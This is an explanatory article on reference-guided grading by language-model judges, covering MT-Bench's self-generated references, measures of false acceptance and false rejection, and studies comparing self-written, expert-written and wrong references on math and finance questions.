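# Reference-guided grading by language-model judges

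## What a reference-guided judge does and how its errors are counted

Reference-guided grading is a way to grade the output of language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. One model, the judge, reads a question and another model's response to it (the candidate response), then grades the response against a reference answer included in the judge's prompt. Researchers have tried the method on arithmetic, financial questions, competition proofs, news summaries and ordinary chat. In each of these uses, it matters how much more often the judge is right when it has a reference answer, and whether that answer makes it reject good responses that look different.

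Developers want an automatic grader because they test each new version of a model on large sets of questions. Human graders remain the standard, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued for using a model instead because it scales and can explain its verdicts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) adds consistency as a reason, since automated grading applies similar tests to different models.

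Cheaper automatic graders existed long before language models could grade. BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an output shares with a reference text. They run quickly, but *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of model judges, describes them as poor at open-ended tasks, where two good responses may share few words. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* similarly criticizes such metrics as brittle when formatting or phrasing varies.

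### What the judge sees

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one response at a time, for example on a scale from 1 to 10 or as correct or incorrect. In pairwise comparison, it sees two responses to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. The choice between them depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Comparing every pair among n models takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons per question, so 10 models need 45 and 20 models need 190, while single-answer grading needs one score per response. Pairwise comparison also requires a second response, which some settings lack. But Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between two responses and may shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

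Zheng and colleagues listed reference-guided grading as a third variation, though it is really an addition to either of the other two, and their appendix has prompts for both combinations. A mock prompt shows what changes. Here is reference-free grading, in which the judge has only the question and the response:

```
Decide whether the response answers the question correctly.

Question: A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05 the same
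day. How long does the journey take?
Response: 135 minutes.

Reply "correct" or "incorrect".
```

And here is the reference-guided version:

```
Decide whether the response answers the question correctly.
Begin by comparing it with the reference answer.

Question: A train leaves at 14:50 and arrives at 17:05 the same day. How long does the journey take?
Reference answer: 2 hours 15 minutes.
Response: 135 minutes.

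Reply "correct" or "incorrect".
```

With the shorter prompt the judge has to work out the journey time, while with the longer one it has to recognise that 135 minutes is the same as 2 hours 15 minutes.

A reference that people have written or verified is called a gold answer. A self-generated reference is one that the judge model wrote in a separate call before grading. The method began this way in the MT-Bench experiment. For longer work such as proofs, the judge may also receive a marking scheme, which lists steps or criteria and the points each earns or loses.

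### Matching the reference and being acceptable

A reference makes grading easier because the judge only has to compare the response with it. Without one, the judge must supply the correct answer itself, and a judge that could not have solved the problem is poorly equipped to grade the response. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) defines the comparison as checking whether the response is semantically or functionally equivalent to the reference, in the context of the question. The paper gives an example from mathematics, where reliable rule-based programs already match expressions to known numerical answers, but a program that verifies an arbitrary expression without a known answer is harder to design.

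The argument works best for checkable questions, those whose responses can only be right or wrong, such as a calculation or a factual question. Even there, it leaves out valid alternatives, which are correct responses that differ from the reference in form, method or content. For example, if the instruction is "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" and the reference is 13, then 11, 17 and 19 are also correct, though none of them matches the reference in any sense.

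The grader has to decide whether a response is an acceptable answer to the question, and a reference makes it easy to check whether the response means the same as one particular answer. If the reference is correct, any response that means the same is also acceptable, so a match is good evidence of correctness. A failure to match is much weaker evidence of an error, because the reference is only one of the acceptable answers. This hardly matters in the train question, where every acceptable answer states the same duration. It matters more for a proof that could take several routes, and for a chat response it isn't even clear which answers are acceptable. A wrong reference is worse still, because a judge that matches responses to it faithfully will accept those that repeat the mistake and reject correct ones.

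Exact string matching, the traditional test for short answers, is stricter than either. *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally as a test of whether the candidate belongs to a given set of reference answers. Most rewordings therefore fail. In one of the paper's examples, the reference for a rise in sea level is "50–140 cm", and the candidate "0.5–1.4 m" scores zero even though the range is the same. Adding more references helps, but writing them is expensive and the full set of correct answers may be large.

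Partial credit for shared words does not solve the problem. Bulian and colleagues describe a question about what is typical of Southern California's weather besides many sunny days. The reference is "infrequent rain", and the wrong answer "rain" scores 0.67 on a standard measure of word overlap. A language-model judge can in principle handle both examples, because it can convert units and notice when a missing word reverses the meaning.

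Requiring a candidate answer to mean the same as the reference is slightly too strict. When asked which acquired condition causes immunodeficiency in humans, one system answered "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication", and human raters accepted this although the reference had only "HIV/AIDS". Bulian and colleagues therefore use a one-directional test, in which the candidate must contain at least the relevant information in the reference and must add nothing misleading and little that is superfluous. A response can therefore improve on the reference and still pass. Whether it passes also depends on the question. "Secondary school" can stand in for "secondary school teachers" when the question has already asked what types of teachers are retiring, but hardly without that context.

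Some designs supply several references so that more acceptable answers can match. In *SAGE-QA* (2026), a judge re-examines answers that failed exact matching. It compares the answer with each human reference separately and keeps the highest score, so the answer needs to agree with only one. The judge receives the references and the answer but not the question, which would make the case of the retiring teachers difficult for it. An acceptable answthat none of the annotators thought of would still match none of the references.

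How strictly a reference-guided judge limits itself to matching responses against the reference depends partly on its instructions. The judge is still a language model, and may be able to recognize on its own that 17 is prime. Zheng and colleagues instruct their judge to consider correctness and helpfulness, and to begin by comparing the responses with the reference. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices*, a guide for developers, describes the reference as a benchmark for evaluating the response. Such wording allows the judge to accept a valid answer that differs from the reference, but only counting the judge's errors can show whether it does.

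### The two errors and the measures built on them

A judge that marks responses as correct or incorrect can make two kinds of error. It can accept a wrong response (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). To count these errors, researchers need to know whether each response is actually correct, which usually requires labels from people. If the judge gives points instead, they first have to choose a pass mark.

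Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on how many of the responses are correct. If 95 of 100 responses are correct, a judge that accepts every response scores 95%.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the proportion of correct responses that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the proportion of wrong responses that it rejects (its specificity). The judge that accepts everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, which is chance level. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing between judges because neither sensitivity nor specificity depends on the proportion of correct responses in the test set. They note that plain accuracy is enough for pairwise comparison, where the labels are balanced by construction.

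Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two graders, corrected for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of items on which the graders agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. As *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains, p_e is found by multiplying the two graders' rates of using each category and adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. Collot and colleagues object to using kappa to select judges because they consider a correction for chance irrelevant when the truth is known, and because kappa's value shifts with the mix of responses. The objection has less force when the human label is one opinion among several, as with the quality of a summary, because agreement may then be all that anyone can measure.

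### An invented example

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The same judge grades the answers twice, first without references and then with them.

| | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 57 | 51 |
| Correct responses rejected (false rejections) | 3 | 9 |
| Wrong responses accepted (false acceptances) | 20 | 2 |
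| Wrong responses rejected | 20 | 38 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 89% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.725 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa against the true labels | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Reported score (responses accepted) | 77 | 53 |

Without references, the judge accepts 57 of the 60 correct responses and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Its accuracy is (57 + 20)/100, or 77%, because it accepts 57 correct responses and rejects 20 wrong ones. The reported score is also 77%, because the judge accepts 77 of the 100 responses. For kappa, p_o is 0.77. The judge accepts 77% of responses and 60% are correct, so p_e is 0.77 × 0.60 + 0.23 × 0.40 = 0.554, and κ is 0.216/0.446, or 0.48.

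With references, accuracy rises to 89%, and every other measure of the judge's quality improves except false rejections, which triple from 3 to 9. The reported score, which was 17 points too high, falls to 53, which is 7 points below the true score of 60.

The sum of the two kinds of error determines the judge's accuracy, and that sum is 23 without references and 11 with them. The reported score is off by the difference between the two, so it is 20 − 3 = 17 too high without references and 9 − 2 = 7 too low with them. A judge can therefore make many mistakes and still report a score close to the truth if its mistakes cancel out.

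Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general rule. If θ is the true share of correct responses, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity, then the expected score is

(q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀).

For a model whose true accuracy θ is 0.60, a judge without references that accepts correct answers with probability q₁ = 0.95 and rejects wrong ones with probability q₀ = 0.50 gives an expected score of 0.45 × 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.77. With references, q₁ is 0.85 and q₀ is 0.95, so the expected score is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.53. The expected score is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. This threshold is about 0.91 without references and 0.25 with them. The judge without references therefore scores all but the very best models too high, while the judge with references scores nearly every model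 worth testing too low.

Collot and colleagues point out that when a judge compares two models, the true difference between them is multiplied by the factor in front of θ, which statisticians call Youden's J. Suppose a second model gets 80 of the 100 questions right, so the true gap is 20 points. The measured gap is 9 points without references and 16 with them. For someone who only wants to know which model is better, the reference helps a good deal, despite the false rejections.

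A reference helps less, on some measures, as the models being graded improve. If the judge has the same two pairs of error rates but grades 1,000 responses of which 900 are correct, it makes 45 false rejections and 50 false acceptances without references, for an accuracy of 90.5%. With references it makes 135 and 5, for an accuracy of 86%. References now appear to do harm, although the judge's error rates have not changed, because so few responses are wrong that the added false rejections outnumber the false acceptances avoided. Balanced accuracy stays at 0.725 without references and 0.90 with them, but kappa for the reference-guided judge drops from 0.78 to 0.51.

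Once the error rates are known, solving the formula for θ removes the bias, and both original scores, 77 and 53, become the correct 60. In practice, Lee and colleagues estimate the rates from a sample that people have also labelled, which adds uncertainty. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the variance of the corrected estimate grows as 1/J², so a weak judge needs far more human labels to reach the same precision.

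The correction also assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on every model it grades. This is especially doubtful for false rejections, which may depend on how closely a model's responses resemble the references. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. The judge rejects 5% of the correct responses from the first, which writes in the style of the references, and 25% of those from the second, which uses different methods. If the judge accepts 5% of wrong responses from either model, the reported scores are 59 and 47. Correcting both with the average error rates gives 67.5 and 52.5, which widens the gap between two equally good models from 12 points to 15.

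## MT-Bench and the judge's own answer as reference

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade math answers against a reference answer it had written itself. It accepted wrong answers much less often than when it graded without a reference. The test covered only ten questions, and its models are now several generations old, but later studies of model judges still adapt its prompts. The study left open how the method works when the judge's own answer is wrong.

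### How wrong answers misled GPT-4

MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions for testing chat assistants. Each question has two turns, an opening request and a follow-up. There are ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. One writing question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. One math question gives the function f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14 and asks for f(2), then for the x at which f(x) = 0. Many different blog posts would be acceptable, but each turn of the math question has one answer. Since f(2) is 0, x = 2 solves the follow-up, and it is the only real solution.

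As a judge, GPT-4 made mistakes on elementary math problems that it could solve on its own. This weakness was easy to miss because, across the whole benchmark and leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with human voters 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Its verdicts on math questions were also consistent, though not always correct. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of the two responses, these verdicts stayed the same 86% of the time, compared with 42% for writing questions.

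In one of these problems, Benjamin buys five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. The total is $280. One response gave $115 and the other $295. In its verdict, GPT-4 correctly calculated the three subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them to get $295 and graded the second response as correct. When GPT-4 received the question without any responses, it answered $280.

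The same thing happened with a reasoning question about whether bananas must cost more than both apples and oranges if oranges cost more than apples but less than bananas. Both responses wrongly answered "false". GPT-4 called both accurate and preferred the one with the clearer explanation, although it answered "true" when it solved the question itself.

Zheng and colleagues concluded that the judge had been misled by the responses it was shown, and they saw a similar weakness in GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1. Their examples come from the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and they warned that later versions might not make the same errors.

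### Three prompts for the same comparison

The default prompt for pairwise comparison has the judge pick the response that better follows the user's instructions and answers the question. It lists six factors to consider: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge compares the two responses, gives a short explanation and then outputs A, B or a tie. The default prompt for single-answer grading lists the same six factors and has the judge finish with a rating from 1 to 10. Neither prompt requires the judge to solve the question.

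Under the chain-of-thought prompt, the judge must solve the question independently, step by step, before comparing both responses with its own answer. Chain of thought means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. The prompt also narrows the grading factors to correctness and helpfulness.

However, the judge still has both responses in its prompt while it solves the problem. One question was how many integers satisfy |x + 5| < 10. The inequality holds when −15 < x < 5, which covers the 19 integers from −14 to 4. One response gave 19 without any working. The other worked through two cases, found the right range and then miscounted it as 20. GPT-4 was told to solve the problem independently, but it repeated the second response's working almost word for word, including the miscount, and chose that response. Without the responses in its prompt, it split the problem differently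 and got 19.

The reference-guided method therefore moves the solving into a separate call. GPT-4 first receives only the question and writes an answer. A second prompt then contains the question, that answer labeled as a reference, and the two responses. In the bookstore example, the prompt would already contain $280 when GPT-4 read $115 and $295. GPT-4 can still make a mistake in the first call, but it cannot copy one from the responses.

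| | Default | Chain-of-thought | Reference-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors to consider | Six, including accuracy | Correctness and helpfulness | Correctness and helpfulness |
| First step in grading | Compare the two responses | Solve the question | Compare both responses with the reference |
| Responses in view during solving | The prompt does not ask for a solution | Yes | No |
| Failures in 20 comparisons | 14 | 6 | 3 |

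The last row gives the result of the experiment. GPT-4 compared the responses of LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B, two small models of the time, on ten math questions. It judged each pair in both orders, making 20 comparisons per prompt. Zheng and colleagues counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct. The failure rate was 70% with the default prompt, 30% with chain of thought and 15% with the reference.

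### How much the ten questions show

With 20 comparisons, these percentages are very imprecise. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, puts the failure rate at 48% to 85% for the default prompt, 15% to 52% for chain of thought and 5% to 36% for the reference-guided prompt. The reference-guided judge was probably better than the default one, since their intervals do not overlap. It is unclear whether it was better than the chain-of-thought judge, because chance alone would often produce a gap as large as 6 failures against 3 (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.45).

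Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the 20 comparisons as independent when they are ten pairs of responses, each judged in two orders. If the order never made a difference, the effective sample would be ten, and the intervals would be about 40% to 89% for the default prompt and 4% to 46% for the reference, which overlap. The order did matter at least once, since there were three failures, and questions that failed in both orders would give an even number. But all three prompts used the same ten questions, so comparing them question by question could be more sensitive than comparing their totals.

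The prompts also differ in more than the reference. The default prompt lists six factors and the reference-guided prompt lists two, so some of the drop from 14 failures to 3 may come from telling the judge to focus on correctness. The chain-of-thought prompt lists the same two factors as the reference-guided prompt, so comparing those two is fairer, but the numbers are too small for a firm conclusion.

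A larger problem is that the failure count includes only false acceptances, so a judge that called every response wrong would have had no failures. False rejections would have been hard to observe anyway with the models chosen. On MT-Bench math, LLaMA-13B won 7.5% of its comparisons and Vicuna-13B 18%, against 66% for GPT-4, so there were probably few correct responses to reject. Math answers like these also have few valid alternatives other than the same number written differently.

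On the question about integers, the judge without a reference accepted the wrong answer, 20, and rejected the correct one, 19. GPT-4's own separate answer would have corrected both mistakes, so a correct reference can reduce false rejections as well as false acceptances. The experiment has no figure for how often it reduces false rejections.

### Errors in the supplied references

MT-Bench scores also depend on references. GPT-4 rates each response from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average over all 160 turns. According to *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), the standard software supplies references by default for the math and reasoning questions. GPT-4 wrote these references as well.

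Krumdick and colleagues reviewed all 40 references, one for each turn of the ten math and ten reasoning questions. They found that 15 (37.5%) were either incorrect or "inconsistent", their term for a right final answer with invalid reasoning. They credit 2024 work by the company Inflection AI with inspiring this review. They then corrected the references by hand and used the questions, along with new ones about finance, to compare self-generated references with human-written ones.

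The audit weakens the case for the original method. GPT-4 could do the bookstore sum when given only the question, but it evidently could not answer many of the benchmark's other questions reliably. An error in the reference's reasoning matters less than a wrong final answer if the judge checks only the result, but it matters more if the judge follows the reference step by step.

Two wrong answers seldom agree, so a wrong reference mostly causes the judge to reject correct answers. The experiment did not count those errors, so its low failure rate of 3 in 20 is compatible with a fair number of bad references.

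A rough calculation shows how much this could affect the published scores. If a faulty reference makes the judge give a correct response 2 points instead of 10, the model loses 8 points on that turn, which lowers its average over 160 turns by 0.05. If all 15 faulty references had this effect, the average would drop by 0.75. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored 8.99 and 7.94 on MT-Bench, a gap of 1.05. The real loss must be smaller, since some of the 15 references had the right final answer. It would fall mainly on models that answer correctly where GPT-4 does not, and a model that made the same mistakes as GPT-4 would lose nothing.

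The human votes may have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues let their voters see a reference solution for some questions, including math and reasoning. If those solutions were the GPT-4 answers given to the judge, a wrong one could have led the voters and the judge to the same wrong verdict, and their agreement would have counted in the judge's favour.

### Questions the judge cannot solve

GPT-4 could solve the bookstore problem when the responses were not in view. A separate call does not help when the judge cannot solve the question at all. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) used a small experiment on judges without references to test whether a model that struggles to answer a hard question also struggles to tell whether a given answer is correct.

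They used problems from the AMC and AIME, two American mathematics competitions for high-school students, and zebra puzzles, in which a set of clues determines who has which attribute. In one of the benchmark's puzzles, three people stand in a line, each with a food, a nationality and a hobby. The person who likes garlic is on the far left. The Thai person is somewhere to the right of the person who does magic tricks. The Chinese person stands between the one who likes cucumber and the one who likes puzzles. The task is to find the Thai person's hobby.

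The Chinese person must be in the middle. Garlic is on the left, so cucumber is on the right, which puts puzzles on the left. The Thai person is to the right of the magic tricks, so magic tricks must be in the middle and the Thai person on the right, with filmmaking as their hobby. A judge without a reference has to work through all these steps to confirm the answer.

On both kinds of problem, White and colleagues found evidence, which they did not consider definitive, that models that struggled to answer also struggled to grade. They noted that this cannot hold for every problem, because some are hard to solve but easy to check. Sudoku is an everyday example. They also assumed that a judge with the true answer would grade correctly. LiveBench avoids the issue by including only questions with an objectively correct answer and scoring them without a model judge.

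Their results describe the models of 2024, and a stronger judge can solve more of these problems. But the same difficulty returns whenever developers write questions hard enough to challenge their newest models, because the judge may be no better at answering them than the models it grades.

### How the judge's mistakes enter its grades

A simple model shows what a self-generated reference does when it is sometimes wrong. Suppose that the judge accepts a response exactly when it matches the judge's own answer, and that the judge answers a share g of the questions correctly. Suppose also that its mistakes are unrelated to those of the model it grades. It then accepts a correct response only if it got the question right itself, so

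sensitivity = g.

It accepts a wrong response only if it made the same mistake. If two wrong answers to the same question agree with probability m, then

specificity = 1 − (1 − g)m.

The judge's false-rejection rate therefore equals its own error rate, and its false-acceptance rate equals that error rate multiplied by m. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and m is 0.25. The table compares a judge that can answer 80% of the questions with one that can answer 50%.

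| | Judge answers 80% correctly | Judge answers 50% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses rejected (of 60) | 12 | 30 |
| Wrong responses accepted (of 40) | 2 | 5 |
| Judge's accuracy | 86% | 65% |
| Reported score (true score 60) | 50 | 35 |
| Reported score of a perfect model | 80 | 50 |

The last row shows a serious limitation for testing models that are better than the judge. A perfect model scores no higher than the judge's own accuracy. To score 100, a model would have to agree with the judge on every question, including the ones the judge got wrong.

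In practice, the judge's and candidate's mistakes are related, because both tend to get hard questions wrong. That leaves fewer correct responses for the judge to reject, and gives the two models more chances to make the same mistake. A real judge also doesn't have to mechanically match responses against its own answer. It can notice that its answer was wrong when it reads a better one, so its error rates have to be measured in experiments.

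### Self-generated references on a larger scale

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested self-generated references with 11 judge models, ranging in size from Gemma 3 4B to Llama 3.1 405B. The judges graded three other models' responses on 21 tasks. The largest share of the data came from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test in 14 subjects. Each judge graded 4,200 MMLU-Pro responses, three for each of 100 questions per subject, while the MT-Bench experiment used 20 comparisons per prompt.

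Each judge graded one response at a time, first with a chain-of-thought prompt and then with its own earlier answer added as a reference. Unlike the reference-guided prompt of 2023, the second prompt still told the judge to solve the question. The judge then compared its new answer with the reference and the response, so it had a chance to notice a mistake in the reference.

With chain of thought alone, the judges were too lenient, even though the prompt told them to work out the answer themselves. On MMLU-Pro, the share of responses they accepted was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was correct. Zheng and colleagues had observed the same tendency in GPT-4.

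The clearest improvement came where the judge had answered the question correctly and the response was wrong, as with Benjamin's books. On these MMLU-Pro items, the judges scored between 0.46 and 0.75 with chain of thought, and between 0.78 and 0.97 with their own answer as a reference. Lin and colleagues call these F1 scores, which combine sensitivity with precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct. F1 as they define it does not work for a group with no correct responses, so the figures are safest to read as a comparison between the two prompts. The difference is large enough to support the idea behind the 2023 experiment, that judges use their knowledge better when they answer the question before reading the response.

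The judge's grading got worse when its own answer was wrong. Lin and colleagues describe how a judge that is confident in its own wrong answer uses it as a reference and penalizes responses that may be correct. The 2023 failure count left out these false rejections.

Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often the judge is right. On MMLU-Pro, self-generated references improved overall grading once the judge could correctly answer more than 50% of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to differ between datasets. The threshold also depends on the measure, since someone who mainly wants to avoid false rejections would need a much more accurate judge than someone who wants to catch wrong answers.

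The main claim of the study is that a self-generated reference ties a model's skill as a judge to its skill at answering. For each response, let G record whether the judge could answer the question, J whether its verdict was right, and A whether the response was correct. The correlation between G and J would be misleading by itself, because lenient judges do well whenever the response is correct. Lin and colleagues therefore used a partial correlation, which removes the linear influence of A:

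r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) r(J,A)) / √((1 − r(G,A)²)(1 − r(J,A)²))

They report this for 33 combinations of judge and dataset. With chain of thought, it was below 0.3 in 25 of them and never above 0.5. With a self-generated reference, it was above 0.5 in 22, and it rose by about 0.35 on average.

However, the correlation rose both because the judge got better at grading questions it could answer and because it got worse at grading questions it could not, so the increase does not by itself show that grading improved. The correlation is still useful for choosing a judge, because it means a model's test results in a subject are a fair guide to how well it will grade that subject with its own references, whereas they were a poor guide with chain of thought.

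The highest correlations came from conversations, reaching 0.93 for Llama 3.1 405B on the writing questions of MT-Bench. A candidate model had compared two responses and output A, B or a tie. The judge had to decide whether this verdict was correct, with human preferences as the standard, and its reference was its own earlier verdict on the same pair. With only three possible verdicts, this task is closer to marking a multiple-choice question than to grading an essay, so the results provide little evidence about using a model's own writing as a reference.

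Lin and colleagues recommend the method when gold answers are too expensive and no stronger model is available, provided the judge answers accurately in the subject. Developers need verified answers to at least a sample of the questions to check the judge's accuracy, so the method only reduces the need for gold answers.

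## Finance questions with expert-written references

An expert's reference can be correct even when the judge doesn't know the answer, so it avoids the main weakness of self-generated references. Krumdick and colleagues measured how much this helps in a 2025 study, revised in April 2026. Besides correcting the MT-Bench references, they collected 160 finance questions with answers written by people, and had annotators label 1,200 model responses. With an expert's answer in the prompt, judges agreed with the annotators far more often on questions the judges could not answer themselves. But the annotators saw the same expert answers, so their labels are of little use for testing whether a judge rejects valid alternatives.

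### The lease question

The finance questions make up the Business and Finance Fundamentals Benchmark (BFF-Bench), a set of 80 two-question conversations. Analysts at a financial services company wrote the questions and reference answers by hand, which took about an hour per question, and checked each answer at least twice. They aimed for difficult questions with one unambiguous answer. Most of the questions require some calculation as well as financial knowledge.

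One conversation is about IFRS 16, the international accounting standard for leases. The first question is how the standard treats short-term and low-value leases. According to the gold answer, the standard allows a simplified treatment in which the company spreads the payments over the lease period as an expense, and telephones are one of its examples of low-value assets. In the follow-up, Abigail leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024, and another $9,000 on March 31, 2025. The task is to show the effect on her accounts for 2023.

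The payments add up to $21,000, or $10,500 a year. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so the expense for that year is $10,500 × 9/12 = $7,875. Abigail has paid only $3,000 of this, so she also records $4,875 as an accrued expense, which she owes but has not yet paid.

Without the gold answer, a judge that hasn't learned the rule could easily accept $3,000 as the expense, because Abigail paid that amount during the year.

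### The labels and the reference conditions

Six models answered the 160 finance questions and the 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. They ranged from Gemma 2 2B, which is small at about two billion parameters, to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models of 2024. The finance questions were hard for all of them. GPT-4o answered 68% correctly and Gemma 35%, while scores on the MT-Bench questions ranged from 50% to 85%.

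Three annotators labeled each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", and the majority determined the final label. Finance analysts labeled responses to both sets of questions, and the researchers helped with the MT-Bench responses. All three annotators agreed on only 54% of the responses, even though they saw the same gold answer. Krumdick and colleagues dropped every response without a majority for "correct" or "incorrect", which left 1,036 of the 1,200. They named the labeled collection VERDICTS.

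Five of the six models also served as judges. Gemma did not, because it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. The judges could reason before deciding, and each verdict was the majority of five runs. In single-answer grading, the judge marked a response correct or incorrect under one of several reference conditions. The table illustrates each condition with the lease question. The wrong reference in it is invented.

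| Condition | What the judge would see as the reference |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Self | The judge's own answer to the question, whether right or wrong |
| Human | The gold answer, with an expense of $7,875, an accrual of $4,875 and the working |
| Wrong | An edited gold answer that spreads the payments over three years and gets $5,250 |
| Random | The gold answer to an unrelated question |

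People made the wrong references by editing the gold answers, keeping the style but changing facts or reasoning so that the final answer was wrong. Whenever the judge was given a reference, it was also told that the reference was always correct. This instruction is stronger than the one Zheng and colleagues gave their judge in 2023, and it leaves less room for accepting an answer that differs from the reference.

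### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Every judge had also answered the questions as a candidate, so Krumdick and colleagues could split the results by whether the judge had answered correctly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the annotators in single-answer grading.

| Judge | Answered correctly: None | Self | Human | Answered wrongly: None | Self | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
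| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.57 |

On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its agreement with the annotators was barely above chance. Giving it its own wrong answer as a reference did not help. The human reference raised its kappa from 0.16 to 0.81, and raised that of Qwen, the weakest judge, from 0.08 to 0.57 on the questions Qwen had missed.

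The figures for GPT-4o are imprecise, with 95% intervals of about ±0.14, because it answered 139 of the 200 questions correctly, leaving at most 61 in the other group. The values also vary with the details of the analysis. A second set of prompts gave 0.10, 0.10 and 0.67 for the three conditions, and the 2025 version of the study gave 0.21, 0.24 and 0.67. The human reference gave by far the highest value each time.

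Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on the questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others. It is hard to say how much of this drop comes from GPT-4o judging worse, because the two groups contain different mixes of responses. Questions that GPT-4o missed are likely to be hard for the other models too, so most responses to them are probably wrong. That alone can lower kappa, even if the judge's error rates are the same in both groups.

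This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues found only a weak link between answering and grading when judges worked without a reference. Their partial correlation controlled for whether the response was correct, while kappa computed separately for the two groups does not. Each judge was also one of the six candidates, so on questions it had missed, about one in six of the responses it graded was its own wrong answer, which gave it another way to make mistakes.

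The comparison between reference conditions does not have this problem, because the questions, responses and labels are the same and only the reference changes. The judges mainly lacked the correct answer, since the gold answer would not have helped so much if the responses to hard questions had simply been difficult to compare with anything.

Krumdick and colleagues also tested pairwise comparison, using 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect response. They ran each pair in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. On questions GPT-4o could answer, its F1 score as a judge was 0.88 without a reference, 0.94 with its own answer as the reference and 0.95 with an expert's. On questions it had missed, the scores were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.90, so using its own wrong answer was probably worse than using no reference.

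### Small judges with good references

If the reference supplies the knowledge, a small model might compare answers with it well enough to replace a large one. In single-answer grading over all questions, Qwen reached a kappa of 0.63 with a human-written reference, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without a reference and 0.52 with one it wrote itself. Krumdick and colleagues concluded that a weaker judge with better references can beat a stronger one.

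The pairwise results in the 2025 version only partly support this claim. Qwen with a human reference scored 0.56, above GPT-4o without a reference (0.47) but below GPT-4o with its own reference (0.64). GPT-4o scored 0.85 with the same human reference, so a small judge is a poor choice if a larger one can use that reference.

However, the model that knows the subject best is not always the best judge. Llama answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o, but in single-answer grading with human references it had a kappa of 0.78, compared with GPT-4o's 0.68. Someone with gold answers for every question would learn more from testing a few judges on labeled responses than from comparing how well they answer the questions themselves.

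A judge is still needed even with a good reference. Krumdick and colleagues tried working without a judge by picking the response in each pair that was more similar to the human reference. METEOR, which measures word overlap, had a kappa of 0.28 with the annotators, and ROUGE had 0.26. The best of five embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare their meanings, reached 0.35. With a human reference, even the worst judge, Yi, scored 0.50, and Llama scored 0.87. But the similarity measures did at least as well as Yi and Qwen did without a reference, when both scored only 0.17.

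### Correctness and authorship

Human references might help because they are correct or because of how people write them. To separate these explanations, Krumdick and colleagues took GPT-4o answers that the annotators had marked as correct and used them as references. They included only questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, so that every question had a verified GPT-4o answer. The table gives kappa overall, then split by whether the judge could answer the question. GPT-4o could answer all of them, so the last column, for questions the judge could not answer, has to come from other judges.

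| Reference | Overall | Judge could answer | Judge could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Verified GPT-4o answer | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

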